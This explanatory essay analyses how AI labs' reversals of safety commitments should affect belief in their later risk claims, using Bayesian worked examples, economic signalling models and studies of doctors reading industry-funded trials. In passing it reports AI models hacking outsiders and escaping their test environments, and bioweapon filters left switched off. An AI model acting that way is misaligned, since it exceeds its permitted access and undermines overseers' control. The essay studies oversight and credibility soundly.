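# How broken promises by AI labs affect belief in their safety claims

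## What do AI labs ask people to believe, and what counts as a credibility failure?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also produce most of the public evidence on how dangerous those models are. A lab tests a model before releasing it, interprets the results and publishes a summary, which is the source of much of what outsiders know about the risk. A safety claim is any public statement by a lab about how dangerous its models are or how well it manages the danger.

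Several labs have gone back on public statements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and later changed those policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades labs on safety. Such a reversal, in which a lab abandons or weakens a public position, promise or policy, may lead people, rightly or not, to believe the lab less the next time it describes a risk.

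Both questions matter more because outsiders mostly cannot check safety claims for themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of labs, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely covers the precise conditions of a test, or whether the lab softened or withheld a bad result. Even outsiders with good access may be unable to pass on what they saw. Anthropic opened internal data to staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential,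 but readers still have to take somebody's word for what was left out.

The lab also has a financial interest in the answer, since it earns revenue by releasing models and loses some whenever it finds that a model needs another few months of safeguards. This gives it a motive to make reassuring claims whether or not they are true, so these claims are weaker evidence than the same claims from a disinterested source. Giving a claim less weight because of who makes it is called discounting.

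### Reassurances, warnings and promises

A reassurance is a safety claim that risk is low or under control, and a warning is a claim that it is high or rising. Labs also make promises about their own conduct, mainly in safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these policies change over time, counted twelve developers that had published one. A typical framework names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, commits the lab to testing whether a model has crossed it, and specifies what the lab must do if it has. Labs also made promises before they had frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers eight commitments that the White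 House secured from fifteen companies in 2023, including one to report publicly on capabilities and safety.

Reassurances and warnings appear mostly in two other documents, system cards and risk reports. Labs publish a system card with each new model to describe its safeguards and how they tested it. Risk reports are broader. In each of its reports, Anthropic covers all its models, including those it runs only internally, and assesses both capabilities and safeguards to determine an overall level of risk. It published the first under its current policy in February 2026 and planned to issue one every three to six months.

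In that first report, the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". A threat model is a description of how a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic based its plain reassurance on four ratings, which ranged from "very low" for AI that automates research to low, with substantial uncertainty, for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This was a warning, although "low" had been reassuring in February. Whether a claim reassures or warns therefore depends partly on what the lab said last time, and some claims do both. For example, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but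 higher than for previous models" in its risk assessment of its Mythos Preview model.

For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It kept this promise in February 2026 with a report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Reassurances and warnings are right or wrong when the lab makes them, whereas a lab can make a promise sincerely and break it later. The difference is less clear when a reassurance depends on what the lab does next. In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Anyone reassured by the assessment is relying on Anthropic's future conduct as well as its measurements.

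### Competence, honesty and promise-keeping

People can doubt a lab for different reasons. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that placing trust intelligently requires some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", a passage quoted in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's national research assessment. The phrase "in the relevant matters" is important because someone can fail in one matter and not in others. A plumber who never arrives on the promised day may still mend the boiler properly and tell the truth about the fault.

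People doubt a lab's competence when they suspect that it has its facts wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave people reason for such doubt in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms its contractors used to give feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked these platforms entirely, and the company later changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". It searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic published all this itself, which is evidence of its honesty, and wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same sort more likely.

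Doubt about honesty is the suspicion that a lab knows more than it discloses. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's work, describes a possible case. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The number mattered because Anthropic's policy, as reworded in April, tied one of its danger thresholds to AI doubling the rate of progress. The public sentence matched the company's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to the threshold. Readers will differ on how serious this omission is, but it was not a failure of competence, because Anthropic had recognized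 the uncertainty and recorded it in the private version.

A lab can also be skilled and truthful and still fail to do what it said it would. Some philosophers treat keeping commitments as central to trustworthiness. Metapsychology's review of Katherine Hawley's book *How To Be Trustworthy* quotes her as saying that "to be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments".

When a lab drops a rule it had promised to follow, it gives direct evidence only about whether it keeps its promises. It takes another premise to conclude that the lab also measured a model's knowledge of virology incorrectly or reported the measurement untruthfully.

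The simplest argument that a broken promise casts doubt on a lab's honesty assumes that the lab never meant to keep it, and so was deceiving people then and may be deceiving them now. But this requires evidence of what the lab intended at the time, because a sincere promise that later became inconvenient would look the same from outside. A better argument is that if competitors or the need for revenue made a promise too hard to keep, the same pressures affect whoever drafts the next risk assessment. This holds even if everyone involved acted in good faith. But openly changing a policy and misreporting a test are different acts, with different penalties if discovered, so a company might be willing to do the first and still refuse to do the second.

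Whether a broken promise casts doubt on a lab's competence depends on the reasons the lab gives. When Anthropic (2026) issued version 3 of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it explained that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. In giving these reasons, Anthropic admitted that it had forecast poorly, which gives readers some reason to doubt its predictions about its own future safeguards but much less reason to doubt its test results.

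Hawley's account somewhat complicates this separation, because she counts implicit commitments, which arise from convention and mutual expectation, as well as explicit promises. A lab that publishes a risk assessment has arguably committed itself to preparing it carefully and truthfully, so carelessness or deceit would also break a commitment. These commitments would still differ from a pledge to pause, and whether a company that breaks one kind tends to break the other is an empirical question.

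### Changed policies, missed promises and false statements

A credibility failure is a reversal, omission or misstatement that gives people reason to trust the lab less. How much less they should trust it, and on what grounds, depends on how the lab acted.

Anthropic changed its policy openly in version 3. It published the new text with a long explanation and said that its new safety targets were public goals "rather than being hard commitments". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this with revisions in which developers made their commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification. An open change is poor evidence of dishonesty and may even be evidence against it. Anthropic had also planned the policy as a living document from the start, so it could say that it had never promised to leave the text unchanged. But that defence implies that the policy's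 promises were always weaker than they appeared, because Anthropic could rewrite them at will.

Labs also change their policies without announcing it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and checked whether each change to what a commitment required was disclosed in the lab's own account of the revision. The account didn't mention 30% of the changes. For about another third, it named the commitment or its general topic but didn't say how the requirement had changed. Counting these as unannounced too brings the total to 64%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and labs left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

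An innocent explanation for the omissions is that the people who write the list of changes record only the ones they know they intended. Zhu points out that they would then omit favourable and unfavourable changes about equally often. An organisation that keeps its public image separate from its actual practice would instead tend to hide the unfavourable ones, and the figures lean that way. The coding behind the figures is somewhat weak, because a language model made the first pass, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded any of them independently.

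Even a marked-up text does not entirely solve the problem. Anthropic described version 3.1 of its policy as two minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five changes that altered a commitment. All five were visible in Anthropic's marked-up comparison, but its written summaries omitted one and only hinted at another. The public text can also change while practice inside the company stays the same or improves, and an outsider cannot tell by comparing the two versions.

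A lab misses a promise when it fails to follow a policy that is still in force. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missed promise led directly to a looser one.

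It can be hard to tell whether a false statement was an honest mistake. February's biological-weapons rating was wrong and, on the evidence so far, an honest mistake. A less clear case is a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a faulty test set-up, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which its models hacked outsiders. The company later walked the statement back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about the letter, and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Without knowing what Anthropic's own investigators believed when it sent the letter, the public cannot tell whether the statement reflects badly on the company's competence or its honesty.

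### What people believe and what they ought to believe

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament, O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which she says talk of a "crisis of trust" confuses: "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." Trust in a safety claim is a matter of how persuasive the claim is, and researchers can measure it by asking people whether they believe the claim. How much belief the claim deserves depends on how likely the lab would be to make it if it were false, which opinion polls cannot establish.

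METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the August report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. The evaluators also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they are right, a reader who rejected the whole section because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February was wrong about the main point, though accepting all of it would have been too trusting.

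Polls on trust in AI companies can also mislead because they measure only general trust. Someone may distrust a lab because it is a big technology company, without having heard of any reversal. Someone else may think worse of a lab because of one broken promise and still believe its latest warning about cyberattacks. To show that a reversal lowered belief in a particular claim, a researcher needs evidence about that reversal and that claim.

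The audience also matters. Researchers have the expertise to scrutinize a claim, but they often have only the lab's own material to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of it, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

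Lawmakers and regulators have less technical knowledge but more power. California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within thirty days, and the European Union's code of practice has signatories send each update to its AI Office. But when Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for the logs of three incidents in which its models had got out of their test environments, he did not get them. Anthropic assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) replied that, without the logs, this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

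The public has neither the expertise nor the power to check the labs' safety claims. O'Neill (2009), in *The quest for trustworthiness*, asks how patients without medical knowledge can judge their doctors, and people who use AI models are in much the same position with the labs. Most of them will hear about a safety claim only through the news, if at all. Most coverage of the August risk report led with the raised misalignment rating. The Next Web thought the switched-off filters were the most serious thing in the report, but they were described in section four.

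## How much should a broken promise lower belief in a later claim?

The standard tool for deciding how far a piece of evidence should move a belief is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. It is simplest in terms of odds: odds of 1 to 1 are a 50% chance, and odds of 9 to 1 are a 90% chance. In a short explainer on the forum LessWrong, DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby state it as

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

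The prior odds express what someone believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When a lab says that a model is safe, the ratio is the probability that it would say so about a safe model, divided by the probability that it would say so about an unsafe one. If the lab would call the model safe in either case, the ratio is 1 and the statement should not change anyone's belief.

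A broken promise affects this calculation only indirectly, because it is evidence about the lab rather than the model. A listener's opinion of the lab determines the ratio to use for the lab's next statement.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two kinds of lab. A candid lab reports what it finds but makes mistakes, so it calls 95% of safe models "safe", but also 10% of unsafe ones. A strategic lab calls every model "safe". A listener is 90% confident that a particular lab is candid, and thinks its new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Nobody has measured such rates for real labs, so the figures only illustrate the method.

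The probability that the lab says "safe" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955 if the model is safe and 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 0.955 / 0.19, or about 5, so hearing "safe" raises the listener's belief that the model is safe from 50% to about 83%. A modest loss of trust matters because the possibility that the lab is strategic, which the listener thinks is only 10% likely, contributes slightly more than half of the 0.19.

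Now suppose the lab had broken a promise before it made the statement. Candid labs break a given promise 20% of the time, because circumstances change, and strategic labs break it 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio for candour is therefore 20/70, and the listener's odds that the lab is candid fall from 9:1 (90%) to 18:7 (72%). The probability of hearing "safe" is now 0.964 if the model is safe and 0.352 if it is unsafe. The ratio is about 2.7, so the same statement raises belief that the model is safe to only about 73%.

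| Promises broken | Credence that the lab is candid | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Belief that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5.0 | 83% |
| One | 72% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Two | 42% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Three | 17% | 1.2 | 54% |

When belief that the model is safe falls from 83% to 73%, the chance that it is unsafe despite the reassurance rises by more than half, from 17% to 27%, which would matter to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. More broken promises lower belief towards 50%, where it started, but never below. A listener who completely distrusts a lab has reason to ignore its reassurances, but would treat "safe" as a sign of danger only if they thought the lab was more likely to say it about unsafe models than about safe ones.

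The lower rows of the table treat each broken promise as separate evidence, but if a lab drops three commitments in one rewrite of its safety framework, for one reason, that is closer to one broken promise than to three. Kept promises are evidence too. In this example, candid labs keep a promise 80% of the time and strategic labs 30%, so a lab that breaks one promise and then keeps another climbs back from 72% to 87%.

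In this example, a false reassurance lowers credence in a lab's candour much more than a broken promise does, even though the reassurance may have been an innocent mistake. A candid lab calls an unsafe model safe 10% of the time, whereas a strategic lab always does. If the lab says "safe" and the model later proves unsafe, credence in its candour drops from 90% to 47%, compared with 72% after a broken promise.

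People who disagree about a real reversal mostly disagree, in effect, about the 20% and the 70%, the chances that each kind of lab would break the promise. If both kinds were equally likely to break it, the breach shouldn't change how candid we think the lab is, however annoying it was.

The example treats doubt about the lab's honesty differently from doubt about its competence. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a theory of how people update on what political sources tell them, also includes a source's bias and expertise separately in the calculation. In the example, the 90% is trust in the lab's honesty, while the 95% and 10% describe its skill. If the broken promise also made the listener think that a candid lab misses 20% of unsafe models instead of 10%, belief would fall a little further, to about 69%.

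### Why a warning can survive distrust

Suppose instead that the lab says "unsafe". A candid lab says this about 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, and a strategic lab never says it. With credence *c* that the lab is candid, the likelihood ratio is

(*c* × 0.90) / (*c* × 0.05) = 18.

A warning raises the listener's belief that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 95%, whether their trust in the lab is 90%, 72% or 10%. Lower trust makes a warning less likely, but by the same proportion for safe and unsafe models, so *c* cancels. Once the lab warns, the listener also knows that it is candid, because a lab that wasn't would have kept quiet.

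*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses a similar case, in which an adviser who may be biased tells a decision maker which of two states the world is in. In the last round, when advisers have no reputation left to protect, a biased adviser always sends the message that favours their side, and an honest one reports what they saw. If the decision maker hears the other message, they can be certain that the adviser is honest, whatever they thought beforehand. The adviser's reputation therefore affects belief only when the message is the one a biased adviser would send.

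The result depends heavily on the assumption that strategic labs never warn, but they might have reasons to. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's April 2026 presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". A lab might also hope that alarm will bring rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

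If strategic labs warn half the time whether or not the model is safe, the probability of a warning at 72% trust is 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.788 for an unsafe model and 0.72 × 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.176 for a safe one. The ratio is about 4.5 instead of 18. At 90% trust it is about 9, so the broken promise halves the ratio. The ratio for reassurances falls less, from about 6.5 to 3.9, which reverses the earlier asymmetry. Even if strategic labs warn at random only a tenth of the time, the ratio for warnings at 72% trust is below 11.

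Which version applies depends on whether anyone can check the warning. In Ding's analysis, a lab can warn only if it has verifiable evidence of the danger, such as software flaws that the software's maintainers can confirm. A strategic lab with a harmless model has no such evidence. But it can still say that its next model may be catastrophically dangerous, because nobody can test that yet. A listener should therefore discount a distrusted lab's vague warning about as much as its reassurances, and discount a documented warning much less.

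Honest advisers can also weaken warnings. In the earlier round of Morris's game, sending the message that biased advisers avoid always improves an adviser's reputation, even if the message turns out to be wrong. An honest adviser who wants people to listen later therefore has a reason to send it even when it is false. If advisers care enough about their reputation, no message conveys any information. In the lab example, a candid lab that wants to look careful might issue warnings about 20% of safe models instead of 5%. The ratio would then be 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5, even if strategic labs never issued warnings.

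### What an interested speaker can convey

The strategic lab in the example is an extreme case because it says the same thing about every model. Most speakers with a stake in what their audience believes share some of that audience's aims. A lab wants to sell its models, but it also wants to avoid a catastrophe. Economists study this situation with models of cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check.

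Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey information, but only coarsely. The speaker divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. According to the summary of this result in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of how AI systems report their own confidence, messages become less informative as interests diverge further, until the listener learns nothing from them, which economists call babbling.

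Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 1, and the lab wants people to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth. Suppose also that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what people believe and what that side wants them to believe. If the lab tried to report exact figures, listeners would expect it to understate them and would correct for that, so it would understate them more, and exact reporting would break down. But the lab can still usefully send one of two messages, "low" for any risk up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above. Listeners who hear "low" believe the midpoint of that range, 0.35, and those who hear "high" believe 0.85. A lab whose model has a risk of exactly 0.7 wants people to believe 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It would prefer "low" if the risk were below 0.7 and "high"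 if it were above.

Each message is therefore honest in a sense, but "low" covers 70% of the range. If the lab wanted people to believe a figure 0.25 or more below the truth, it could not credibly send even two distinct messages. If nobody suspects a lab of lying, a stronger interest in a reassuring answer may still widen the range of risks it calls "low".

Repeated dealings change a speaker's incentives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a listener who doesn't know the speaker's motives and can judge them only by what the speaker does. Even an ill-intentioned speaker then benefits from being accurate for a while to build credibility, and later exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in their work on espionage, write that in the models that followed, early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which destroys trust thereafter. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman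 and Weber, 2020) reports a milder pattern in an experiment with people, where leaders held back advice that might have profited them, to keep their credibility for later.

Sobel's theory implies that a lab's track record is good evidence about its next routine claim but weaker evidence about the claim with the most money at stake. A candid lab would publish ten accurate system cards about models that posed little danger, but so would a strategic lab that was waiting until it had more to gain from lying. Strategic labs also have a motive to issue an occasional honest warning to build their record, which makes it harder to assume that they never do.

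Labs' safety claims are rarely pure cheap talk, though, because an employee may leak the real results or a court may demand them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies cases between cheap talk and theories in which speakers can withhold information but not lie. In these cases, lying is possible but has a downside for the speaker. A system card roughly fits this description, since a lab can choose favourable wording quite freely but would take a greater risk by inventing a test score.

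A lab can also back its words with a costly signal, an action it would find too expensive if its claim were insincere. The obvious candidate is holding back a finished model that could earn money. The cost has to be high enough to deter imitators, a condition that *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) applies to states trying to show they are willing to fight. If looking careful is worth $100 million to a strategic lab, a $50 million gesture won't distinguish it from a candid lab, because both would pay for it.

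According to the same work on deterrence, a state that can commit to a rule for signalling before it learns how resolved it is no longer needs its signal to involve a large sacrifice, because the rule gives the signal its meaning. A lab could do the equivalent by committing, before it runs a test, to publish the result whatever it is. But this works only if people believe the lab will follow its rule, and a record of broken promises weakens that belief. A lab with such a record may have to make sacrifices to send signals that a more trusted lab could send with almost none, or give up the option of going back on its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, calls actions that give up this option foreclosure guarantees. A lab might offer one by giving an outside body a real veto over release.

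### What to make of silence

Publishing less shouldn't help a distrusted lab, according to a well-known argument called unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how the firm with the most favourable information discloses it first. The audience then knows that any silent firm has something less favourable to report, so the firm with the second-best news discloses to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until every firm has disclosed. Applied to labs, the argument implies that readers should assume the worst about any test result missing from a system card.

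For this to work, firms must be unable to lie about what they disclose, disclosure must have no downside for them, and the audience must know that the firm has the information. None of these conditions fully holds for AI labs. Outsiders often don't know which tests a lab ran, so they can't tell whether a result was hidden or the test was never run. Disclosing some details would help an attacker or a competitor. A speaker can also stay silent because it is unsure of its audience's preferences, as the title essay of the Blue Sky post argues. A lab's investors and its regulators may well disagree about whether a very capable model is good news.

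Ding gives a further reason, specific to rival labs, by analysing a lab that finds proof its model is dangerous and must choose whether to publish it. Publishing helps others prepare defences, which also benefits the lab because an accident would hurt the whole industry. But it also suggests to a competitor that the lab has made progress, and the competitor may speed up. The lab publishes if the benefit, minus the expected loss from the competitor speeding up, exceeds the cost of preparing the report. Ding assumes that this loss is larger for labs with a valuable lead, which implies that they stay silent more often. So a leading lab that is silent about a danger may be protecting its lead, and even a lab that is truthful when it speaks might do this.

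In this analysis, a lab can prove that it found a danger but can't prove that it didn't. Labs with nothing to report are therefore silent too, so silence is less conclusive than it would be under full unravelling. If half of all models are dangerous and labs report a fifth of the dangers they find, silence lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 44%.

The lab in Ding's model is not altruistic, but its interest in preventing a shared accident can be enough to make it warn. This counts further against the simple picture in which strategic labs never warn. Paying labs to report dangers would produce more warnings, but over much of the range Ding considers, it would also make rivals more likely to accelerate after each warning.

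### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The worked example assumes that candid labs break 20% of their promises, which may be too low for the promises that matter most. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how someone can make a promise for good reasons and later have equally good reasons to break it. A government wants to discourage people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't protect any built there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to build levees, so they build the houses anyway, and the government builds the levees. Similarly, the promise of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to give it no patent protection.

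Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because the action that was best to promise is no longer best when it is time to act. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen without short-sightedness. It can also happen without bad faith, since the government in their examples wants what is best for society throughout.

A pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready, fits this pattern quite well. The lab benefits when it makes the promise, through public goodwill, easier recruitment or the hope that rivals will follow. The promise becomes hard to keep later, when the lab has a powerful model, incomplete safeguards and competitors that have not stopped. By then it already has most of the benefit. If it believes the world is safer with a careful lab in the lead, it may sincerely conclude that keeping the promise would do harm.

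A listener who expected the lab to break its promise would have discounted the promise when the lab made it, and would learn little about the lab's candour when the lab broke it. Suppose competition is fierce enough that candid labs break such promises 60% of the time and strategic labs 70% of the time. One broken promise then lowers the listener's belief that the lab is candid only from 90% to about 89%, and their belief in a later claim of "safe" from 83% to 82%.

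Lenders to governments appear to reason this way. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1985) starts from the observation that countries have mostly defaulted in identifiably bad times, usually only in part, and have often been able to borrow again soon afterwards. In its theory, lenders distinguish an excusable default, which both sides implicitly understood might happen in bad conditions, from an unjustifiable repudiation, and a country loses its reputation only if it repudiates.

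It is harder to judge whether competition excuses a lab. Labs could foresee competition when they made their promises, and a promise to pause is of little use if it lapses whenever a rival keeps going. Lenders can also observe a war or a recession directly, whereas the public relies partly on the lab's own account of the pressure it faces. But a lab that openly says what has changed, and keeps the parts of its promise it still can, is more like a country that partially defaults than one that repudiates its debts.

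The competition that excuses a reversal may also affect the lab's next risk assessment. If it leads a candid lab to pass 20% of unsafe models instead of 10%, the listener's belief in a claim that a model is safe falls to about 77%, even though the listener thinks the lab is almost as likely to be candid as before. The listener should then ask about the testing team's deadlines and staffing, which have little to do with anyone's character.

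People can also trust whoever makes a promise and still doubt that the promise will be kept. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Drazen and Masson, 1994) studied governments that had pledged not to devalue their currencies. Even a tough government may devalue if unemployment rises far enough. If unemployment is persistent, refusing to devalue today can make a later pledge less credible because it leaves the economy weaker. The paper found support for this in European interest rates. By analogy, a lab that holds back a model at a great loss to itself shows that it meant its promise, but it may fall so far behind competitors that it cannot do so again.

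A kept promise is stronger evidence of honesty when breaking it was tempting. In *Collateral and Reputation* (2025), a theory of secured lending, a borrower who repays even after the pledged asset has lost value signals honesty, because defaulting would have paid better. By the same reasoning, breaking a promise that would have been easy to keep looks worse than breaking one that threatened the company.

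### Evidence that doesn't rest on the lab's word

All the calculations so far concern claims made without evidence. Most safety claims come with some evidence, and the more of it a listener can check, the less the speaker's record matters. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each assert something odd about rocks without evidence, it is reasonable to believe the geologist far more. When speakers give their arguments and references, the listener can judge those directly and rely less on the speaker's standing.

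In the worked example, suppose that the lab with one broken promise also publishes the complete transcripts of a test, and that an outside expert confirms a favourable result. If safe models pass this test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, the result has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the result doesn't depend on whether the lab is candid, multiplying this ratio by the one for the lab's own claim gives about 8.2, which raises belief to 89%. That is higher than the 83% justified by the lab's unsupported claim before it broke the promise. Someone who dismissed the whole document because of its source would have stayed at 50%.

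Trust in the lab still matters, because labs choose which tests to run and which to publish. A listener can verify every transcript from five published tests without knowing that the lab ran fifty. The last calculation holds only if the result doesn't depend on the lab's candour, which isn't true if a strategic lab kept trying tests until its model passed one.

A lab also cannot make up for lost trust by repeating itself. A second "safe" from the lab at 72% trust adds little, because a strategic lab would have made both statements anyway. Even if a candid lab ran an entirely fresh assessment before speaking again, the two statements would have a combined ratio of only 3.2, for a belief of 76%. If the second statement merely restated the first assessment, belief would stay at 73%. Treating the two statements as independent evidence would wrongly give a ratio of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.5, and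 a belief of 88%. However many reassurances the lab gives, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, because there is a 28% chance that the lab would issue all of them about an unsafe model.

Repeated reassurance can even lower trust. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian theories in which listeners use their trust in a source to judge its message and also use the message to judge the source. An implausible statement therefore lowers trust in whoever made it. In the worked example, strategic labs say "safe" about every model and candid labs say it about only half of theirs, so a single "safe" lowers belief that a lab is candid from 90% to about 83% before anyone checks the claim. Listeners therefore have a reason to doubt a lab that has never reported bad news, even if it has kept all its promises.

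## Do people discount findings when they learn who paid for them or that the source is inconsistent?

Much of the experimental evidence on how people treat sources with a stake in the result comes from studies of doctors, who regularly read drug research paid for by the company that sells the drug. In a typical experiment, researchers write several versions of a short summary, or abstract, of a drug trial, each disclosing something different about its funding. They assign the versions to doctors at random, so any difference in belief too large to be chance must come from the disclosure.

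### Doctors reading drug trials

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American internists, who specialize in adult medicine, to rate invented trials of invented drugs for high blood fats, diabetes and angina. Each doctor read three abstracts, which described methods of low, medium and high quality. The abstracts listed either no funder, a large drug company, or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, the company version also disclosed that the lead author had a financial tie to the company.

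The doctors were good at telling strong methods from weak ones, and they trusted the stronger trials more. But they also judged the company's trials less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a commentary on the experiment in The Incidental Economist, reports that these differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the methods. The doctors rated the company's trials below both the NIH's and those with no named funder.

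*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an earlier experiment with similar results. Readers of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, received an article on treating shingles whose authors declared either that they worked for a fictional drug company or that they were clinicians with no competing interests. Readers found the article less valid and less believable when its authors declared that they worked for the company.

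Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, did not find that disclosing industry funding lowered credibility. They emailed Dutch psychiatrists one of four abstracts about a fictitious antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Two of the abstracts disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and that the second author was a consultant for the company. Psychiatrists rated credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with this disclosure and 4.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, ran from a fall of 0.47 points to a rise of 0.28, so a large discount is unlikely but a small one is possible.

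A trial with French general practitioners found a similar result. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions, and disguised the drugs and the authors. Each of 354 doctors read one abstract, which disclosed nothing, the funder, or the funder and the authors' financial ties. Average confidence in the conclusions was 3.6 out of 10 with no disclosure, 3.8 with the funder named and 3.2 with both disclosed. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, the researchers designed the trial to detect only a large effect, of about 1.3 points, and say they cannot exclude a smaller one.

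| Experiment | Abstracts per doctor | What the company version disclosed | Did the doctors know the aim? | Effect of disclosure on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | Three | Funder and lead author's financial tie | Yes | Lower |
| Tijdink and colleagues | One | Funder and second author's consultancy | No | No clear effect (−0.12 points) |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | One | Funder alone, or funder and authors' ties | No | No clear effect (+0.2 or −0.4 points) |

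The American doctors may have discounted more because they knew what the researchers were looking for. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the experiment, reports that participants knew the study was about funding disclosures. Doctors who know this may answer the way they think a sceptical doctor should. Reading three abstracts with different funders also invites comparison, whereas someone reading a single abstract would have to compare it with others from memory.

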